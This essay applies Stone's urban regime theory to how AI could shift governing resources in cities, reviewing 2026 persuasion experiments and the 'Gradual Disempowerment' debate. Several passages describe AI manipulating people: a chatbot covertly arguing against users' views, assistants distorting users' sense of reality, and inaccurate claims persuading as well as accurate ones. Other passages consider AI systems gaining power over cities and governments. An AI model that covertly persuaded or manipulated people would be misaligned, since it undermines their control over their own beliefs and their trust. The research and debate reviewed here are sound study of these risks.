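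*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. As a baseline, other participants chatted about something unrelated to politics.

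The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters included four world champions, who helped choose the topics and had weeks to prepare.

| Human persuaders | Average shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
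| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims also persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, which is worrying if we hope voters will catch the mistakes.

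In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the baseline, the AI raised donations by 21 pence on average and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found sizable effects on political behaviour. So AI can sometimes get people to act, although donating part of a small bonus takes much less commitment than attending council meetings for fifteen years.

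Most of the effect also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no lasting effect on donations.

### What happens outside a paid conversation?

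People in these experiments had agreed to sit through a conversation meant to change their minds, but outside a study they can end the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more realistic danger by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot quietly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation.

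Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. One likely reason is that most people seldom talk to a chatbot about economic policy, so the covert version had few chances to argue. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the threat, because a chatbot can't force anybody into a political argument.

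This is reassuring, but one point can decide a close vote. A one-point shift across the whole electorate would have passed San Francisco's 1983 measure on developer fees, though it would not have defeated the 1986 limit on offices. A shift that broad would require a chatbot that nearly every voter used, and people's answers in a study may not match their votes. Still, a company with a popular chatbot might come closer to reaching nearly every voter than any canvassing campaign.

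CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how American campaigns are already using AI to text with more voters than before, sometimes to persuade them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), however, Karthik Tadepalli argues that the impressive results of AI persuasion experiments haven't shown up in real politics. Their absence is evidence against the idea that AI can already produce majorities on demand, but it doesn't rule out small effects, which would be hard to spot among everything else that happens in an election.

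Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. The richest campaigns could afford the best systems, which would favor people who already have money. Or, if everyone had equal access, the companies that build the systems would control the resource and could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The researchers also suggest that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with better-funded rivals. It might have helped San Francisco's poorly funded campaigners against office towers.

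### When residents let a chatbot decide what they think

Organised support is worth having only if residents know what they are supporting. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations in which an AI assistant might weaken people's control over their own beliefs, values or actions. In their example, someone must decide whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, press her to put economic needs above nature, or write a public comment for her that doesn't reflect her view.

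The researchers, two of whom work for Anthropic, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values or does afterwards.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000 cases daily. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about society and culture, and less than 1 per cent of those about software.

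In a separate set of user-rated conversations, these patterns became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users also tended to rate conversations with these patterns above average, so a company that trains its assistant to please people in the short term might encourage the problem.

The study has little direct evidence about city politics, and most of its worrying examples involve romance, family conflict or personal crises. But it identifies something that the persuasion experiments miss. Many of these users had no argument to resist, because they asked the assistant what to think or say and then accepted the answer. A neighbourhood group could similarly send the council 500 letters supporting a plan without anyone having thought much about it. The council would see organised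 support, but the letter-writers might not turn up when the plan ran into trouble.

They could also stop using the assistant whenever they liked, so it wouldn't hold their support in the full sense. None of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows an AI system holding any resource in that sense, so the second column of the table names only people and their organisations.

| Resource | Present holders | Direction of change | Strength of the evidence |
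|---|---|---|---|
| Investment money | Companies, banks and governments | Towards technology companies where cities want data centres | Good for individual deals, weak for cities in general |
| Land | Private owners and public bodies | Developers are buying sites for data centres | One detailed case |
| Expertise | City staff, consultants, companies and civic groups | Cheaper for everyone, with some risk of dependence on software companies | Thin, mostly examples of AI as a tool |
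| Public funds | City, state and national governments | Possibly smaller for cities that tax wages | Reasoning about the future, with no measured loss |
| Legal authority | Elected officials, the people they appoint, and courts | Little formal change | Clear for the law, weak for everyday administration |
| Organised public support | Residents, associations, parties and campaigns | Persuasion is getting cheaper, and AI companies may gain influence over it | Strong for short-term opinions, weak for lasting organisation |

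## Which human goals would fail if AI systems held the resources

People and their organisations still hold every governing resource, and nearly all of these holders need other people. Banks need borrowers, employers need workers and governments need taxpayers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them, and that AI could end that need.

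People influence institutions deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, but also simply because institutions need them. A government that depends on skilled workers' taxes has a reason to run good schools even if it doesn't care about children. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent, so businesses need people as both workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues think the importance of this need is easy to overlook because institutions in every society so far have depended on people.

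Suppose that AI systems can do almost any job better and more cheaply than people. A company that keeps people in charge loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that holds back worries about its rivals. Employers and ministries each make a sensible local decision, and eventually a strike does the employer no harm because it didn't need the strikers. This can happen without any AI system disobeying anyone or planning a takeover.

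If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would come to depend on the government at the same time as it stopped depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which get most of their money from sources such as oil rather than from taxing their people.

*Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI usage, makes the same comparison but overstates it. It describes most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Both are fairly rich and provide free schooling, but neither lets its citizens vote the ruler out. So a government that doesn't need its people's taxes may still look after them, but it has less reason to let them decide how. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has stayed one, which fits the paper's advice to pass the tax before governments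 come to rely on AI revenue.

### Comfortable but powerless

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live well, perhaps better than now, but make a shrinking share of the decisions. In the absolute case, they struggle to get necessities in an economy that looks rich.

Growth from AI could raise a family's income and still leave it unable to afford housing and energy. A hypothetical family earns $50,000 a year and spends $15,000 of that on housing and energy. Growth from AI doubles its income to $100,000. If housing and energy prices rise by half, the family pays $22,500 for them and is much better off. But if AI companies compete for the same land and electricity and push prices up tenfold, the same home and power cost $150,000, more than the family earns. Films and tutoring might be almost free by then, but they wouldn't make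 up for the loss of housing and heat.

Relative disempowerment could also look like good government. Kulveit and colleagues accept that crime and petty corruption might fall and public services improve. Elections could continue, with politicians relying on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones. Protest would matter less to a government that could predict it, and machines would replace the police officers and soldiers who might refuse an order.

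### Applying the matching rule

Stone's 1993 article is about American cities, and Kulveit and colleagues don't sort goals by the resources they need. Using Stone's typology to work out which goals AI might put out of reach is therefore an untested inference.

If a resource passes to a holder that won't trade it, and nobody else can supply enough of it, every agenda that needs it fails. Stone's lists are cumulative, so losing a resource that a less ambitious agenda needs also defeats the more ambitious ones.

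| Resource that becomes unavailable | Maintenance | Development | Progressive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Probably fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Investment money | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Development expertise | Survives | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Capacity to inform and involve citizens | Survives | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Mass involvement | Survives | Survives | Survives | Fails |

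Losing investment money ends three agendas, while losing mass involvement ends only one. Yet mass involvement is the hardest of these resources to build, and American cities have usually found investment money much easier to get.

The opportunity agenda fails in every row. If each resource independently has a 10 per cent chance of becoming unavailable, a development agenda, which needs five resources on Stone's list, has a 59 per cent chance of keeping them all. The chance is 53 per cent for a progressive agenda, which needs six, and 48 per cent for an opportunity agenda, which needs seven.

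The gap between the agendas disappears if the resources are all lost together. If there is a 10 per cent chance that one holder gains everything, each of the three agendas has a 90 per cent chance of survival, however ambitious it is. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses to be linked, because companies can turn money into political influence and use that influence to make more money. Stone's ranking matters less the more closely the losses are linked.

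San Francisco's limit on offices is an exception to the table because it needed hardly any investment. Losing investors wouldn't have ended the limit, but it would have reduced the number of offices the limit applied to.

### Three agendas in Baltimore

Baltimore's rebuilding of its harbour was a development agenda, and its agreement to give school graduates preference for jobs was close to an opportunity agenda. An imagined future Baltimore that also made harbour developers pay for affordable homes would have all three of Stone's more ambitious types.

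If AI systems controlled nearly all the investment money available to Baltimore and had no use for anything the city could offer, the harbour would stay as it is. The housing rule would remain in force but produce no homes, because no developer would come to pay for them. The job agreement would gradually lose its effect as employers stopped expanding. The church federation, BUILD, could still draw a crowd to its meetings, and the city could still require its contractors to pay a living wage.

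Now suppose the money is available but residents have stopped organising. They take their complaints to an AI assistant, which deals with most of them, and BUILD's meetings dwindle. Rebuilding the harbour becomes easier, if anything. The housing rule can last as long as a few hundred committed people keep watching the council, but the job agreement will fail because it needs thousands of families to take part.

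The job agreement could also fail without any AI system holding a resource. In the earlier game between students and employers, an employer gained 3 by hiring a qualified graduate. If software can do the same work for a gain of 4, hiring the graduate leaves the employer 1 worse off than buying the software. Trust can't solve this, however hard the students work. The city would have to pay the employer at least 1 per job or require local hiring, so it would need public money or legal authority to replace the employer's lost incentive to hire. Stone's lists leave out this danger because he could assume that employers needed workers.

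### Would a country still pay for schools?

Universal schooling needs money, teachers, a law that requires attendance, families willing to send their children, and a government that wants to provide it. Kulveit and colleagues attribute public education partly to states' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers, and they credit investment in education with helping South Korea and Taiwan become democracies within two generations.

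In a hypothetical country, the government spends $10,000 a year on each child's schooling for 13 years, or $130,000 in total. Each graduate then pays $5,000 a year more in tax than an unschooled adult would, for 40 years. Ignoring interest, the government collects an extra $200,000 and gains $70,000 per child. If automation cuts the extra tax to $1,000 a year, the government loses $90,000 per child.

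AI could also reverse that result. If AI tutoring brings the cost of school down to $3,000 a year, the government spends $39,000, collects $40,000 and is $1,000 ahead again. Schooling could survive the loss of most graduates' earning power if teaching became cheap enough. But if the country had laid off its teachers and relied on one supplier of lessons, that supplier would have a lot of influence over what children learned.

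Governments also pay for things that bring in no revenue. They spend heavily on pensions because pensioners vote and most workers hope to become pensioners. Parents vote too, so a democracy could keep its schools long after the economy had stopped needing graduates. This is a real problem for the argument that states look after only the people they need, though a smaller one if people's right to vote itself depends on the state needing them, as Kulveit and colleagues think it partly does.

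Children might give up on school while the government is still trying to educate them. Kulveit and colleagues expect families and firms to invest less in skills once they believe machines will soon make those skills worthless, even if the jobs still exist. A twelve-year-old who expects no job at twenty-five has much the same reason to stop studying as the discouraged students Stone described.

### Is maintenance safe?

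A maintenance regime needs very little on Stone's list, but it does need taxpayers and staff, which Stone could assume a city had. They pay for street lights, drive the rubbish lorries and run the payroll. If a city handed all of that to AI systems it couldn't replace, and those systems stopped cooperating, routine services would fail along with everything else.

However, AI might well run these services cheaply and competently. Relative disempowerment could therefore resemble an excellent maintenance regime, with clean streets and low taxes but nobody able to start anything new. Under absolute disempowerment, even routine services would fail. In the cities Stone studied, people tired of a maintenance regime could try to assemble a coalition for something else, but residents who had lost control of the necessary resources could not, and they might not notice the loss for years.

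### Blocked, rationed or impossible to hand over

An outright refusal to provide a needed resource blocks a goal, as when no employer in Baltimore will offer a graduate a job. The city can then look for another holder of the resource or try to develop its own, for instance through public ownership.

More often, a goal would probably survive, but on the holder's terms. A holder that wants something has a reason to make a deal, because refusing would forgo any gain from it. Suppose a project is worth $100 million to a city and costs the holder $40 million to supply. If a rival would do it for $50 million, the holder can't charge more than that. Without a rival, it can charge nearly $100 million, and the city gets its project but almost no net gain. The holder might also want something other than money, such as a harbour district without affordable homes.

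Some goals would fail even if the AI systems holding the resources were generous, because people have to take part in achieving them. Self-government is the clearest example. An AI system might choose better laws than any council, but residents who couldn't reject its choices wouldn't be governing themselves. Learning is similar, since a tutor can help a child learn to read but can't do the reading for her.

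*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI really served people's interests, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and an AI that understood the situation better could give them more effective control over it. This is a fair point about goals such as clean water, where most people care about the result, not who achieves it. It is less convincing for self-government. Residents already delegate most decisions to councillors and officials, and they can do so and still govern themselves as long as they can take the decisions back. That requires a legal right to do so and enough people who still know how to run the city.

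### What could people still offer?

Stone borrowed the British political theorist Bernard Crick's definition of politics, in which different interests get "a share of power in proportion to their importance to the welfare and survival" of the community. He also quoted the Norwegian political scientist Stein Rokkan: "Votes count but resources decide." If Crick and Rokkan were right, people whose work nobody needed would be in a weak position even if they could vote.

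People might still sell things that buyers value because a person made them. But *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) warns that online platforms could take most of the extra money buyers pay for such work by controlling which work counts as human and which buyers see it, so a potter with many admirers could still earn very little.

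Legal authority is probably worth more. Google needed Hermantown's permission to build, and residents won concessions by delaying that permission. An AI system that wanted land or power would have similar reasons to bargain, as long as people controlled the permits and could enforce them.

People could also keep supplying one another. A city that lost access to the best AI tutors would still have adults who could teach children to read, and neighbours could still repair houses. Losing the cheapest supplier would make a goal fail only if people couldn't achieve it without that supplier. They would still need their own land, energy and tools, which is another reason the price of land and energy matters so much.

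### Losses that people stop noticing

If Stone was right that people favour goals that look achievable, they may stop wanting whatever AI makes unachievable. Suppose the residents of a city want ten things from its government and get six, so a survey shows 60 per cent of their wishes met. Three of the six then become impossible. Over the next twenty years, residents stop wanting those three and the four they never got. They get all three of the things they still want, so a new survey shows 100 per cent of their wishes met, although the city achieves half as much as before.

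Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI systems will change what people want by producing most of what they read and watch. Stone's mechanism works without persuasion. Residents who have never seen a training programme lead to a decent job can conclude for themselves that campaigning for such a programme is pointless.

Some changes of this kind would be harmless, just as it is no loss that few people today want a better horse-drawn tram. Asking residents what they would choose if it were possible might help to tell harmless changes from harmful ones, as might comparing their answers with those from places that still have the resource. Stone also recommended studying history for its "suppressed possibilities", a phrase from the sociologist Barrington Moore. For example, an old campaign leaflet can show that people once thought a goal was worth fighting for.

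Psychologists have evidence for an opposite tendency, called reactance, in which people want a freedom more when they feel that someone is taking it away. Both effects seem plausible at different times, because people who lose something suddenly are likely to resent the loss, while their children may never have expected to have it.

The speed of change therefore matters, and it may vary between industries. In the economic model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), people lose work gradually where firms mix human and AI labour. But where each firm uses only humans or only AI, human-only firms can disappear suddenly once AI production becomes cheaper. People would get used to gradual losses more easily. Sudden losses would be harder to hide, but would leave people less time to organise before they lost their bargaining power.

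### Cheap help and human owners

AI could also make ambitious agendas easier to carry out by reducing the amount of each resource they need. In San Francisco, for example, cheaper construction could do more for affordable housing than any change in the fee on developers. Kulveit and colleagues themselves expect AI to provide mentoring and educational support on a scale human providers can't match.

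This is a strong objection to the idea that AI only takes goals away. The risk of refusal remains, though, because a city that needs only a tenth as much of a resource still fails if it gets none. Help from AI can also undermine the goal it serves. For example, an AI that tutors a student for a job may be able to do that job itself.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that even if nobody earns wages, people will still own companies, land and shares, so the profits from AI will go to humans by default. If AI systems earned money of their own, governments could tax it at more than half and give the proceeds to people. The post acknowledges that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and predicts that power will become concentrated in their hands. It estimates that the disempowerment of everyone by AI that otherwise works as intended is about a tenth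 as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

That estimate is only a guess, but the argument behind it seems right in the near term. Still, it may not matter much to a poor resident of Baltimore whether an AI system or a dozen shareholders refuse to invest. The main advantage of human owners is that a government can tax them, sue them or change the law they rely on.

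Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would last. They note that English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, co-author David Duvenaud imagined a small group of people who legally own a huge machine economy but neither produce anything nor make its decisions. He questioned whether anyone would keep respecting their property rights, though he stressed that the outcome was far from certain.

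Another reply in the discussion of *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* compares living on capital with living on a pension. Workers who lose their savings can earn more, but pensioners who lose their pension may have nothing else to live on. The discussion also cites the British monarchy, where officials still collect taxes in the king's name but he can't spend the money as he likes. A sceptical commenter answers that kings didn't lose their power quietly, since one of them was beheaded first. This is a good correction, because even if formal power may fade slowly, its holders tend to fight for it.

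*How to Count AIs* (2026) is a legal paper that would have AI agents act through human-owned companies. It relies on politics to prevent human disempowerment, on the grounds that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. But it also describes how owners might willingly give up some control of their companies' resources. If a company did well, its owner might reward the AI by letting it use some of the company's assets for the AI's own goals.

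An AI system that held the resources might also supply them willingly. New York's governor paid for child care because she wanted it too, and an AI system that shared residents' goals would have a similar reason to help. The matching rule requires only that the coalition gets the resource, so every agenda could still succeed if the AI systems chose to help. But residents would have to know whose goals the system served. In the same online discussion, one of the paper's authors expects AI systems inside governments to serve the institution's interests, which may differ from those of the people nominally in charge.

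### Would people fight back?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks these predictions leave out most of what people do when technology threatens them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) examines Kulveit and colleagues' account and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He objects that both describe feedback that makes the problem worse but none that would slow it down, so society seems to move towards disaster with hardly anyone trying to stop it.

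Jedlička has plenty of historical counterexamples to draw on. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

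He calls a sufficiently large reaction to an expected technological breakthrough a "social singularity". People's response would change how AI develops, possibly before the breakthrough arrived. Predicting human disempowerment could therefore help to prevent it. He imagines two hostile blocs, one of people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and the other of people it has pushed aside.

Jedlička is probably right that the path won't be smooth, but his examples are less reassuring about where it ends. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed scripts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of leverage to disappear. His bloc of AI loyalists could also defend the new order against everyone else.

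*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* summarises a further reply by Subramanyam Sahoo, who argues that institutions delegate more to AI because people are inefficient, that people lose the ability to do the work themselves, and that resistance becomes steadily harder. This fits the worry about cities that let their planners or teachers go. It also means the best time to resist may be before most people see a reason to.

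Competition between countries weakens the argument from divergence, since a government may feel forced to copy a rival's automated army. School boards and city councils face much less of this pressure. A country could automate its defences and still keep people in charge of its towns, though it would lose some efficiency.

Resistance is also an agenda, so the matching rule applies to it. San Francisco's campaigners and the Galician platforms found it easier to stop projects than to start them. People with votes and legal authority but little money might therefore be able to keep AI out of a town hall or a classroom for decades, but they would find it much harder to create good jobs for the people AI had displaced.

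Jedlička accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, and that people could lose control permanently. He doesn't claim resistance would succeed, and he warns against assuming that societies will escape this danger because they have escaped others.

### Where the theory runs out

Stone took competitive elections and private investment for granted, and his four types make sense only where both exist. The rule can therefore help identify which goals are exposed, but only while people still elect governments that need outside money. It works best for relative disempowerment, and perhaps only in its early stages.

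*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises a similar problem for Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument assumes that today's institutions serve people fairly well. American cities have served their residents very unevenly. Poor residents had little access to the necessary resources long before AI, so a change in who holds them could make things worse for these residents, or occasionally better.

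Goals would still need resources without elections or private investors, but Stone's ordering of agendas by difficulty might no longer hold. If AI systems owned the investment capital and chose the mayor, giving every resident a good education could be easier for them than letting a neighbourhood veto a new road.
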